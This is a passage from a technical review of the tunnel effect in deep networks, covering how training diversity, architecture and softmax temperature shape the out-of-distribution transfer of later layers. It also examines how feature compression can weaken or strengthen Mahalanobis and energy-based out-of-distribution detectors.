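VGGm-17 scored 52.0% on ImageNet-100, where chance is 1%, so its alignment on the flowers was about 0.51 × 0.14, or 0.07.

Harun and colleagues then sorted the networks by average retention and found 39 strong tunnels (below 80%), 13 medium (80% to 90%), 8 weak (90% to 95%) and 4 negligible (95% or more). These counts partly reflect the study's design, because 40 of the 64 networks used only 32 × 32 images and half used no augmentation.

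A network can have high retention and poor features, because $r$ compares the network only with itself. Two of the four networks with a negligible tunnel were small ViTs that reached about 36% accuracy on ImageNet-100 at 32 × 32 pixels. They retained over 95% of their best OOD accuracy, but their OOD accuracy at the penultimate layer averaged only about 32%. VGGm-17, trained on large images with augmentation, had a longer tunnel and retained 89%, but its OOD accuracy at the penultimate layer averaged 52%.

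### Why accuracy on the training task misplaces the tunnel

In VGGm-17 at 32 × 32 pixels, the 95% rule places the start of the tunnel at layer 14, but accuracy on the OOD datasets began falling at layer 9. Between those layers, probes on the training classes were still improving while probes on other classes were getting worse, yet the 95% rule counts these layers as part of the extractor. In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the decline began at about the layer that the 95% rule gives, so this mismatch did not show up. With the same VGGm-17 at 224 × 224 pixels, the decline began at layer 13.

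The layers that the 95% rule selects can also learn a lot that is specific to one task. Harun and colleagues repeated the tunnel-swapping experiment with ResNet-18, training it on 50 ImageNet classes and then on 50 others. When they joined the first extractor to the second task's tunnel, accuracy on the first task fell from 64.0% to 37.6% at 32 × 32 pixels, and from 74.4% to 54.3% at 224 × 224. In the original experiment with VGG-19, this swap did not reduce accuracy.

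The results for recovering the first task also differed. After training on the second task, fine-tuning the extractor together with the first task's tunnel restored first-task accuracy at low resolution to 51.4%, against 45.6% for fine-tuning the extractor alone. In VGG-19, fine-tuning the extractor alone had recovered more accuracy. The experiments differ in architecture, dataset and number of classes per task (50 against five), so it is unclear which difference matters. But the claim that tunnels are interchangeable between tasks does not hold in general.

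### Classes, images, augmentation and resolution

To isolate each variable, Harun and colleagues compared pairs of results that matched as closely as possible on the others. They measured the differences with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random value from one group is larger than a random value from the other, minus the probability that it is smaller. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to have higher values, and an absolute value of 1 means that the groups do not overlap. Harun and colleagues call an absolute value of 0.474 or more large and one below 0.147 negligible.

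| Change | OOD performance retained | Cliff's delta | What else differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 as training data | 35.8% to 73.4% | 0.758 | images per class; one of the eight OOD datasets |
| no augmentation to augmentation | 64.3% to 78.4% | 0.370 | length of training, in some networks |
| 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels | 68.6% to 78.4% | 0.198 | resolution of the OOD images |
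| early downsampling to none | 64.9% to 84.4% | 0.531 | little |
| VGGm-11 to VGGm-17 (depth) | 89.2% to 69.4% | 0.539 | number of parameters |
| 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 filters in the first layer | 76.7% to 66.7% | 0.306 | the whole architecture |
| 75 to 168 parameters per training image | 87.2% to 62.8% | 0.680 | the whole architecture |

The number of classes affected retention much more than the number of images did. Harun and colleagues trained VGGm-11 on 10,000 images divided among 10, 50 or 100 classes. Retention was 29.6% with 10 classes, 68.7% with 50 and 79.6% with 100. With 100 classes, they then raised the number of images per class from 100 to 700. Without augmentation, accuracy on the training classes rose from 26.1% to 47.5%, but retention stayed between 74% and 80%. A plausible reason is that a ten-class task needs only nine directions in feature space, so training does little to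 preserve the others. Most of the original tunnel experiments used ten classes.

Augmentation raised average retention from 64.26% to 78.41% over 256 matched pairs. It moved the start of the tunnel from layer 14 to layer 22 in one network, and from block 11 to block 15 in another. Some networks trained for fewer epochs with augmentation (40 instead of 100 for the smaller ViT). The shorter training probably does not explain the difference, since the rank of VGG-19's deep layers fell within the first 75 gradient steps.

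Raising the resolution from 32 to 64 pixels did not significantly change average retention, and most of the gain came between 64 and 128. The effect also differed between networks. Without augmentation, ResNet-18's retention rose from 41.3% at 32 pixels to 80.8% at 224, but the smaller ViT's fell from 95.3% to 63.6%. The ViT's accuracy on its training classes rose from 36.5% to 62.5%, while its average OOD accuracy stayed at 32%, because its earlier layers improved for other tasks but its last layers lost the improvement. With augmentation, the same ViT retained over 93% at both resolutions, and its OOD accuracy rose from 32.6% to 45.8%.

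### Architecture

The cleanest architectural comparison tests early downsampling. VGGm halves its feature maps five times, which shrinks a 32 × 32 image to a single position. Harun and colleagues built a variant with the same number of parameters, VGGm†, that skips the first two halvings and so keeps a 4 × 4 grid. Retention rose by about 20 points. In VGGm-11 with no augmentation, accuracy on ImageNet-100 also rose from 52.2% to 63.1%. In one matched pair, VGGm-11 had a tunnel from layer 7 to layer 10, while its variant had none on any of the OOD datasets.

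This result may also explain why tunnel results for ResNets differ so much between papers. Harun and colleagues kept the original ResNet design, in which a first layer with 7 × 7 filters and a pooling layer shrink a 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8 before the first stage. Their ResNets had some of the strongest tunnels in the study, with 41.3% retained in ResNet-18 and 38.5% in ResNet-34 at 32 pixels without augmentation. For the CIFAR experiments in *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk and colleagues used 3 × 3 filters in the first layer and removed the pooling, and those ResNets had no tunnel by the 99% rule. The training data also differ, but the tunnel in a small-image ResNet seems to depend heavily on how much the first layers shrink the image.

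Depth lengthened the tunnel most in the VGG family, but VGGm-17 also has twice as many parameters as VGGm-11, so the comparison does not separate depth from size. The effect was weaker in the other families. Retention fell from 70.5% in ResNet-18 to 62.8% in ResNet-34, and from 87.0% in ViTs with 12 blocks to 83.7% in ViTs with 18. The difference between the ViTs was negligible by Cliff's delta.

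The comparison of first-layer filters is weak evidence about the effect of filter size, because the two networks compared, VGGm-17 and ResNet-18, also differ in skip connections, number of parameters and downsampling. The trend also does not extend to the ViTs. Harun and colleagues treat the ViTs' 8 × 8 patches as a still larger first filter, but the ViTs retained 85.4%, more than either convolutional group.

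The test of overparameterization has the same problem. It compares VGGm-11 (about 75 parameters per training image) with ResNet-34 (about 168), so architecture family, depth and downsampling also change. The experiment on images per class is a better test because the architecture and the number of classes stay fixed. VGGm-11 has 9.46 million parameters, or 946 per image with 10,000 images and 135 with 70,000. Retention was 79.6% in the first case and 77.2% in the second, so a sevenfold change in overparameterization made almost no difference. This counts against the original explanation, in which excess capacity is the main source of the tunnel.

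Because the variables interact, Harun and colleagues also fitted a regression model that predicted each metric from eight variables. They estimated each variable's influence with SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs. The regression explained 62% of the variation in retention. The number of classes had the strongest positive influence on retention, followed by augmentation, while resolution mattered most for ID/OOD alignment. The choice between a convolutional network and a ViT mattered least. ViTs had the highest average retention (81.7%, against 75.4% for VGGm and 69.0% for ResNets), but their alignment was the lowest because they were less accurate on small training sets.

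### Pretrained backbones and the revised hypothesis

People who reuse a network usually download one already trained on a large dataset, called a backbone, rather than train one on ten classes of tiny images. Harun and colleagues probed eight public backbones trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Five of them were trained with self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels.

| Backbone | Training | OOD performance retained |
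| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 82.0% |
| ResNet-50 | self-supervised (SwAV) | 86.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network | supervised | 95.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, second version | self-supervised (FCMAE) | 95.4% |
| ViT-B | supervised | 96.2% |
| ViT-B | self-supervised (MAE) | 97.9% |
| ViT-B | self-supervised (MUGS) | 99.5% |
| ViT-B | self-supervised (DINO) | 99.7% |

Only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. Harun and colleagues describe it as weak, although both versions fall in the medium band on their own scale. The loss varied widely between datasets. The supervised ResNet-50 retained 99.5% on CIFAR-100 and 99.8% on STL-10, but 65.7% on flowers and 37.3% on aircraft. A test with only everyday objects would have found no tunnel. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk and colleagues tested their own ImageNet ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and found a loss of only 5%. Overparameterization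 cannot explain why only ResNet-50 had a tunnel, since it has about 20 parameters per training image and ViT-B has about 67.

Self-supervised training was associated with higher retention in ResNet-50 and ViT-B, and with slightly lower retention in ConvNeXt. The backbones came from different groups and were trained with different augmentations, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the training objective.

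Based on this evidence, Harun and colleagues revised the tunnel hypothesis, which Masarczyk and colleagues had originally applied to "sufficiently large" networks. In the revised version, a network of $N$ layers still has an extractor of $K$ layers followed by a tunnel, but $K$ is proportional to the diversity of the training inputs, and $K = N$ if the diversity is high enough. Diversity here covers the number of classes, the variation that augmentation adds, and resolution. The experiments support the claim that $K$ increases with diversity, but they do not test whether the increase is proportional. The revised hypothesis also leaves out architecture, although removing two early halvings eliminated a tunnel with the same data.

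### Small logits at the start of training

Softmax temperature is another cause that the revised hypothesis leaves out. *Unpacking Softmax* shows that a high temperature makes the deep layers compress more even when the training data is diverse. The paper's normalized drop in accuracy is close to 100% minus the retention defined above. When Masarczyk and colleagues raised the temperature for ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet, the rank of the logits fell from 947 to 128 and the drop grew from 5% to 22%. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100, the drop grew from 6% to 52%. They also adjusted the learning rate and the number of epochs in these runs, but kept the classes, images and architecture the same.

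For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the drop in transfer performance was 12% at temperature 1, 37% at 10 and 49% at 100. At temperature 10 the logits still had their full rank of 99, so transfer worsened before the rank of the output changed.

This work also offers an explanation for the clear tunnels in VGGs. The logits of a randomly initialized VGG-19 are orders of magnitude smaller than those of a ResNet, and small logits have the same effect as a high temperature. An ordinary VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 lost 64% of its best accuracy on new data, and raising the temperature made little further difference. When Masarczyk and colleagues lowered the temperature of VGG-19 to match the logits of ResNet-18, the compression weakened and moved to deeper layers. The two networks still learned different solutions, so logit size explains only part of the difference between VGGs and ResNets.

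They traced other settings to the same cause in MLPs with eight hidden layers:

- Smaller initial weights gave smaller logits and a lower rank after training. Adjusting the temperature so that all the networks started with equally large logits brought them to nearly the same rank.
- The adjustment did not work in the other direction. Very small initial weights reduce the rank of a deep network's features before training begins, and a lower temperature could not restore it.
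- Layer normalization, which rescales the activations within each layer, prevented the collapse even when the logits started small.

ViTs and ConvNeXt use layer normalization, which may contribute to their high retention. Layer normalization is not enough by itself, since the small ViT lost more than a third of its best accuracy at 224 pixels without augmentation. The expected effect of width is also doubtful. Masarczyk and colleagues argue that wider layers should compress less because they produce larger activations, but in the original experiments VGG-19 and ResNet-18 had longer extractors, and so shorter tunnels, at a quarter of normal width.

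### How far the new data lie from the training data

The aircraft results for ResNet-50 suggest that retention depends on the new dataset as well as the network. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (*Layer by layer, module by module*, 2026) tested this with an 86-million-parameter ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the much larger dataset from which the 1,000-class ImageNet comes. They probed every block on 11 datasets. On flower images, probes on the last blocks were about as accurate as any. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, accuracy rose through the middle blocks and then fell. When they fine-tuned the network on each dataset first, accuracy rose all the way to the last block.

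They concluded that the last layers do worse mainly because of the shift between pretraining data and new data. Their ordering of the datasets is weak evidence for this. They had no direct measure of the shift, so they ranked the datasets by the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks, which also falls when a dataset is difficult. The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence, because with the same network and the same images, the last layers did worse before fine-tuning but not after.

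According to Odonnat and colleagues, *Layer by Layer* (2025) attributed middle layers' advantage to autoregressive pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of its input. Among its vision models, only the autoregressive one did better in the middle. But the models were tested on ImageNet, which was already in their pretraining data. The supervised ViT's results on noisy images show that middle layers can do better without autoregressive training. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained classifiers on middle layers of frozen ResNets and ViTs, and Odonnat and colleagues cite it for the same trend under distribution shift.

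In a later, larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed 15 supervised, self-supervised and autoregressive vision models, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, on 18 datasets. They read features from eight points in each block, the last of which is the block's output. The harder the dataset, the more the best location tended to improve on the final output (rank correlation 0.87). When they trained a probe on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on corrupted ones, the best depth moved towards the input as the corruption grew more severe.

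The gain from choosing the best location shrank as the amount of pretraining data grew. That choice removed 15.7% of the errors in supervised ViTs, 12.1% in DINOv2, 10.8% in the autoregressive AIMv2 and 7.6% in DINOv3, which had seen the most data. The number of parameters had no significant effect. These results agree with the revised tunnel hypothesis that broader data helps and that model size matters little. Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge that the published models they compared also differ in architecture and training objective.

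These gains overstate the tunnel because they come from choosing both a layer and a point inside the block. Choosing the best block output alone recovered only 31.9% of the gain. Even so, on Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings, DINOv3's middle layers beat its last one. A backbone with almost no tunnel on photographs can therefore have one on images far from its training data. For detection, which is measured separately, *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports gains from middle layers of pretrained networks on near OOD inputs.

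### Language models

In language models, the last layer is often not the best one to probe, but using it loses little accuracy. Odonnat and colleagues also probed nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 24 text classification tasks, and the best location lay between 50% and 70% of the depth. For Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 57.6% at the final output and 61.6% at the best location, a ratio of 93.5%. The ratios for the other eight models were between 94% and 97%. On the scale of Harun and colleagues, these are weak or negligible tunnels, even though the best location could be any point inside any block. When the probes read only block outputs, moving from the last block to 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points.

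The revised hypothesis would predict small losses if the next token counts as a class, since a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that in 14 models the effective rank falls to a minimum in the middle layers and then rises again, whereas the rank in the tunnels of VGGs and MLPs stays low to the end. This rank describes how the tokens within a prompt vary together, so its values are not comparable with ranks computed across images.

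Language models may still make poor use of their later layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) used causal interventions, which change a model's internal activations and track the effects, and found that the second half of the layers does not build further on what earlier layers computed. When a shallow model was compared with a deep one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers. In the original tunnel experiments with MLPs, by contrast, the extractor ended at layer 4 no matter how many layers followed.

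## When compression weakens a detector and when it strengthens one

The tunnel effect seems to imply that a detector should avoid the deepest layers. This assumes that deep layers compress their features, that compression removes information about unfamiliar images, and that a detector needs this information. The compression is well documented in VGGs and MLPs. The evidence that it removes information comes from linear probes, which Masarczyk and colleagues trained on labelled images of the new classes. A detector does not have these images.

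As Harun and colleagues state it, the tunnel hypothesis is that the tunnel hinders OOD generalization. It does not cover detectors. Whether compression harms a detector depends on how the layers compress and how the detector computes its score.

### Why linear compression alone does no harm

The Mahalanobis score allows an exact answer for one kind of compression. Suppose that a layer multiplies the features $z$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and adds a vector $b$, so that $z' = Az + b$. The class means become $\mu'_c = A\mu_c + b$ and the shared covariance becomes $\Sigma' = A\Sigma A^\top$. The new squared distance is

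$$(z'-\mu'_c)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(z'-\mu'_c) = (z-\mu_c)^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A\,(z-\mu_c) = d_c(x).$$

The matrix cancels, so every Mahalanobis distance stays the same, and so do the AUROC and FPR95. This holds for the means and covariance estimated from training images, because the estimates transform in the same way. In exact arithmetic, such a layer could shrink 500 of 512 directions a millionfold without changing the detector's scores, because the Mahalanobis distance measures each direction relative to its spread, which shrinks by the same factor.

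An ideal linear probe would not lose accuracy either, since multiplying its weights by $(A^{-1})^\top$ restores its original outputs. But real probes train for a limited number of epochs, so their weights may never grow large enough to use a very faint direction. A drop in probe accuracy can therefore mean either that the information is gone or that it is only faint.

The fall in numerical rank is even weaker evidence about the Mahalanobis score. Masarczyk and colleagues computed the rank from the covariance of all the features, which includes differences between classes, whereas the score uses only the covariance within classes. If the class means move apart and nothing else changes, the numerical rank can fall while the within-class covariance stays the same.

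Other scores lack this protection. If a layer shrinks one direction by a factor of 100, that direction's contribution to the squared Euclidean distance falls by a factor of 10,000. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between feature vectors, also changes when a layer shrinks some directions more than others. The detector of Kim and Yoon builds on a variant called Mahalanobis++, which rescales each feature vector to length one before computing the distance. Because this rescaling comes after the linear map, uneven shrinkage generally changes the score, though a rotation or a uniform change of scale does not.

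### How compression can hide an unfamiliar input

Compression can damage the Mahalanobis score by deleting directions. Rescaling the features so that the within-class covariance is the identity matrix turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary Euclidean distance. A linear map that deletes directions then replaces the vector from a class mean to an image's features with its projection onto the remaining directions. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so linear layers can't increase the distance to a class mean. An image that is unusual only in the deleted directions will look normal afterwards.

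Deleting directions can also help a detector by removing noise. For Gaussian features, the squared distance of an ID image to its own class mean averages 512 in a layer with 512 features, with a standard deviation of 32. An unfamiliar image that lies five standard deviations out in one direction and is ordinary in the other 511 averages 536. This is less than one standard deviation above the ID average, so a detector would miss most such images. If a later layer keeps only ten directions, including the unusual one, the ID average is 10 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the unfamiliar image averages 34, more than five standard deviations higher.

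A nonlinear layer can move unfamiliar images onto the class means. The ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has a feature whose values for frog images are near −2, with a spread of 0.5, and an unfamiliar image has the value −10. Along this feature, the image's squared distance from the frog mean, in units of the spread, is $(8/0.5)^2 = 256$. After the ReLU, the frog images and the unfamiliar image all have the value 0, so the feature no longer distinguishes them.

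Researchers who estimate a network's uncertainty from a single pass call this problem feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as the mapping of OOD inputs to ID regions of feature space, which defeats any score based on distance or density. Despite the similar name, it differs from neural collapse, which describes how the features of the training classes are arranged and leaves open where unfamiliar inputs land. A standard remedy is to constrain the feature extractor $f$ so that distances between features stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

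$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \;\leq\; d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \;\leq\; K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d_I$ and $d_F$ measure distance in the input and feature spaces. The lower bound stops different inputs from landing on the same features, and the upper bound keeps the features smooth. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) reports that a method with this constraint, DUE, beat all the other single-pass methods at telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

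Networks usually meet the constraint with skip connections and limits on how far each layer can stretch its input. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) traces most of the benefit to the skip connections, which also weakened compression in the tunnel experiments. It also found that another proposed remedy, training the network to reconstruct its input as well, did not prevent the collapse of features that are useless for classification. Keeping more information isn't always better, however. When a network trained on plain MNIST digits had to encode colour in its features, its performance on coloured digits fell.

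The covariance estimate itself can also cause harm. Inverting a covariance matrix is numerically unstable when some variances are close to zero, so detector builders often add a small constant to every variance first. Take a feature that the later layers discard, with a mean of 0 and a within-class spread of 1, and an unfamiliar image with the value 5. The squared distance is $5^2/1^2 = 25$. Now let the tunnel shrink the feature a hundredfold, so that the spread is 0.01, the variance 0.0001 and the image's value 0.05. Without regularization the squared distance is still $0.0025/0.0001 = 25$. If the builder adds 0.01 to the variance, it becomes

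$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.0001 + 0.01} = \frac{0.0025}{0.0101} \approx 0.25,$$

and the image looks entirely ordinary. The same constant would have made almost no difference before the shrinkage, when the distance would have been $25/1.01 \approx 24.8$. With only tenfold shrinkage it would have been 12.5, because the feature's variance would then equal the constant.

Some estimators scale the constant to the average variance of the features. This protects the score when a layer shrinks all directions equally, but not when it shrinks one direction relative to the rest. A pseudo-inverse has the most extreme effect because it completely ignores directions whose variance falls below a cut-off. A Mahalanobis detector on a tunnel layer may therefore fail because of a default software setting, even though the features still contain the information.

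### How compression can expose one

Compression can also make an unfamiliar image easier to detect. Suppose two classes have means at −1 and 1 on some feature, with a within-class spread of 0.5, and an unfamiliar image lies at 0. Its squared distance to either mean, scaled by the spread, is $(1/0.5)^2 = 4$. If a later layer reduces the spread to 0.1 without moving the means or the unfamiliar image, the squared distance rises to $(1/0.1)^2 = 100$. ID images have an average squared distance of 1 to their own class mean in both cases.

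This is consistent with the invariance result. A linear map of this feature would shrink the gap between the means by the same factor as the spread, and linear maps of many features can't raise the distance either, so the increase from 4 to 100 must come from nonlinear layers.

The gain depends on where the nonlinear layers put the unfamiliar image. If they tighten the classes but also move the image from 0 to 0.95, its squared distance is $(0.05/0.1)^2 = 0.25$, and the detector accepts it. A classifier's training objective covers only images of the training classes, so it doesn't require unfamiliar images to stay in the middle.

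The tightening must also carry over to new ID images. If the training images of a class have a spread of 0.1 but held-out images have a spread of 0.3, the held-out images average a squared distance of 9 instead of 1. The unfamiliar image at 0 is then about 3.3 standard deviations from each mean when the spread is measured on held-out images, compared with 10 when it is measured on training images.

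Neural collapse extends the two-class example to many classes. Kim and Yoon assume that all class means are the same distance $K$ apart and that every ID image lies within a radius $\epsilon < K/2$ of its own class mean. If $\epsilon$ is $0.1K$, an ID image is at most $0.1K$ from its own mean and at least $0.9K$ from every other mean. With ten classes, a point at the centre of the arrangement is about $0.67K$ from every mean, much farther than any ID image is from its own.

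They found this pattern in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ID images had a small Mahalanobis distance to one class mean and large distances to the others, while OOD images had a less pronounced minimum. The variance of the distances across classes was lower for OOD images on all six OOD datasets used with each network. These measurements come only from the penultimate layer, so they show that OOD images often lie away from the class means there, but not that they do so more than at earlier layers. The geometry also requires enough features. A thousand equidistant class means need at least 999, and ViT-B has 768. Kim and Yoon give this as the reason the separation was weaker on ImageNet with that network.

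### Which directions make the Mahalanobis score work

The examples so far show that compression can hurt or help, depending on whether unfamiliar images differ along the faint directions or along those that separate the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, measured this for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. They rewrote the squared distance in terms of the covariance matrix's eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

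$$d_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{512} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad y_i = u_i^\top (z - \mu_c).$$

Each term in the sum is the squared deviation along one direction, divided by the variance in that direction. Splitting the sum gave one score from the nine directions with the largest variance, which together held about 70% of the total variance, and another from the remaining 503.

| Score on the final features | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
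| --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, all 512 directions | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, directions 1–9 | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis, directions 10–512 | 94.05% |
| Euclidean distance | 89.33% |
| Mahalanobis without classes, all directions | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis without classes, directions 10–512 | 93.94% |

The faint directions alone did as well as the full score, and the strong ones did slightly worse than plain Euclidean distance. The last two rows ignore class labels and use the distance to the mean of all the training images, with one covariance matrix for the whole set. This also did as well as the original score, so knowing where each class lies did not improve detection in this test.

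The faint directions are almost useless for classification. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a logistic regression on the first nine directions of the class-free version, it classified 94.1% of images correctly, the same as with all 512. With directions 10 to 512, it classified only 20.5% correctly, where chance is 10%. Yet those 503 directions gave an AUROC of 93.94% for out-of-distribution detection. The form of the softmax classifier inspired the Mahalanobis score, but most of the score's power here came from parts of the features that the classifier hardly uses.

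The tunnel shrinks variation that doesn't help to separate the training classes. This hurts a detector on a tunnel layer because the signal is in directions that already have low variance, and once the tunnel shrinks them further, a fixed constant in the covariance estimate could erase them. But the features in this experiment came from the end of a trained ResNet, and the low-variance directions still worked there. Compression had therefore not removed the signal by the final layer, at least in a family of networks with weak tunnels.

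Kamoi and Kobayashi admit that they chose the cut at nine directions arbitrarily. They also tested this split on only one network and one OOD dataset, of house numbers. These differ from CIFAR-10 images in colour and texture, which may well show up in directions that a classifier of animals and vehicles ignores. But images of new animal species might fall between the class means, where the strong directions would matter more.

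They also tested whether combining the Mahalanobis score with ODIN, a softmax-based detector by Liang and colleagues, improves detection, as it should if the two use different information. With a DenseNet (a convolutional network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers) trained on CIFAR-100 and detectors tuned on SVHN, the AUROC on TinyImageNet was 68.2% for ODIN, 74.1% for the class-free Mahalanobis score and 86.3% for both together. With a ResNet trained on the same data, the combination reached only 70.0%, against 85.1% for the Mahalanobis score alone. The two scores seem to use different information, but a combination tuned on one OOD dataset can perform poorly on another. These scores drew on several layers of the network, not just the last.

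### The trade-off between detection and transfer

Two research groups have varied the strength of compression and measured its effect on both tasks. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained at a high softmax temperature, which compress more. They expected stronger compression to bring the average feature vector of the OOD data closer to a right angle with each class mean. They measured this with the average absolute cosine between the two,

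$$\text{OrthoDev} = \operatorname{Avg}_c \left|\frac{\langle \mu_c,\, \mu^{\text{OOD}}\rangle}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert\mu^{\text{OOD}}\rVert}\right|,$$

which did fall at high temperature. They then tested NECO, a detector built on this right-angle property.

| Network | CIFAR-10 (ID) against CIFAR-100: ordinary | High temperature | CIFAR-100 (ID) against CIFAR-10: ordinary | High temperature |
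| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 77.8% | 87.5% | 63.7% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 74.0% | 86.2% | 62.4% | 76.4% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 98.1% | 98.3% | 92.4% | 94.0% |

AUROC rose in every case, by 10 to 14 points in the ResNets and by less than two in the ViT. So the high-temperature ResNets were better at detection, even though they transferred worse. Across many trained networks, those with higher probe accuracy on new data were worse at detection, and the relationship was roughly linear.

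NECO relies on the geometry that the high temperature strengthens, so it may benefit more than other detectors would. It's also a weak detector on ordinary CIFAR ResNets. When Gul and colleagues compared detectors on their own ResNet-18, NECO reached an AUROC of 76.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, while the softmax baseline reached 88.8%. The two papers used different networks, but the comparison suggests that compression lifted NECO only to about the level the softmax baseline reaches without compression. Masarczyk and colleagues also compared whole networks, so their results don't show which layer of a given network detects best.

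*Controlling Neural Collapse* (Harun et al.) compares layers in five networks trained on ImageNet-100. Each network has an encoder followed by a projector. The encoder is a standard VGG, ResNet or ViT, trained with an extra term that resists collapse by pushing nearby feature vectors apart. The projector acts as an artificial tunnel and consists of two fully connected layers whose weights stay fixed in the evenly spread geometry of neural collapse.

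They measured collapse with

$$\mathcal{NC}1 = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. Lower values mean tighter classes. For detection they used the energy score, $\log\sum_k \exp f_k(x)$, where $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$. It is high when at least one logit is large. Transfer error is the error of a probe trained on the new dataset, and the figures are averages over eight OOD datasets.

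| Network | Part | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error (FPR95) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-17 | encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG-17 | projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18 | projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-34 | encoder | 0.74 | 50.7% | 85.1% |
| ResNet-34 | projector | 0.25 | 61.6% | 70.5% |
| ViT-Tiny | encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
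| ViT-Tiny | projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |
| ViT-Small | encoder | 1.61 | 51.1% | 91.4% |
| ViT-Small | projector | 0.82 | 62.6% | 82.1% |

In all five networks, the compressed layer was worse for learning new classes and better for detecting them. The same pattern appeared across the layers of VGG-17 on four OOD datasets. The correlation of NC1 was 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error, so more collapsed layers tended to detect better and transfer worse. On these results, poor transfer from a layer is a sign of better detection, not worse.

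Results varied widely between datasets. For VGG-17, the projector cut the detection error on CIFAR-100 from 98.1% to 48.2%, but on photographs of aircraft only from 99.7% to 99.0%. Even with the better layer, the detector accepted about two thirds of OOD images on average. The choice of data may be part of the reason. The training classes include many breeds of dog and a tabby cat, while one OOD dataset consists of cats and dogs and another, STL-10, includes both. Some OOD images therefore show animals that the network had learned to recognize.

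Collapse was also not enough by itself. Harun and colleagues trained many variants of VGG-17, and their detection errors don't follow NC1.

| VGG-17 variant | NC1 where detection was measured | Detection error (FPR95) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fixed classifier on top of the fixed projector | 0.09 | 69.5% |
| no extra training term in the encoder | 0.26 | 67.5% |
| one projector layer instead of two | 0.38 | 87.4% |
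| main design | 0.39 | 65.1% |
| projector with trainable weights | 0.50 | 74.0% |
| ordinary VGG-17 without a projector | 0.77 | 94.9% |

The most collapsed variant was a worse detector overall than the main design. Its detection error was much lower on CIFAR-100 (26.5% against 48.2%) but much higher on flowers (73.0% against 42.4%). The variant with a single projector layer was about as collapsed as the main design, yet its projector detected no better than its encoder. The ordinary VGG-17 had tighter classes than the main design's encoder but a higher detection error. Something other than NC1, perhaps the normalization or the projector's width, must explain much of the improvement.

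These results also provide little evidence about the Mahalanobis score. The energy score depends only on the logits, so it ignores changes in the features that don't affect the logits, and any overconfidence in the network's last block carries over to it. NC1 also misses some changes in the features, because the pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_B$ is zero outside the directions in which the class means differ. With 100 classes there are at most 99 such directions, so in a layer with 512 features, NC1 ignores the spread in at least 413 others. Directions of that kind carried most of the signal in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. An energy detector could therefore gain from a tunnel that damages a Mahalanobis detector on the same layer.

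No published study appears to have located a tunnel with linear probes and then run the same distance-based detector on the layers before and after it. Harun and colleagues come closest with their layer-by-layer correlations for VGG-17, but they used the energy score and did not mark where a tunnel began. Gul and colleagues compared the last three stages of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using the cosine similarity between an image's features and the nearest class mean. ID images scored close to 1.0 at each stage. Images from SVHN, LSUN and two other datasets scored about 0.75 to 0.90 and tended to score lower with depth, so the gap widened towards the end of the network.

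Gul and colleagues did not test whether their network had a tunnel. In the original tunnel experiments, the extractor of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 took up 13 layers, so the tunnel began at roughly the last stage. If it also began there in Gul and colleagues' network, separation improved inside the tunnel. Combining the three stages still gave better detection than using the last stage alone, so the earlier stages held some signal that the last one had lost or obscured.

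## Mahalanobis distance measured at several layers

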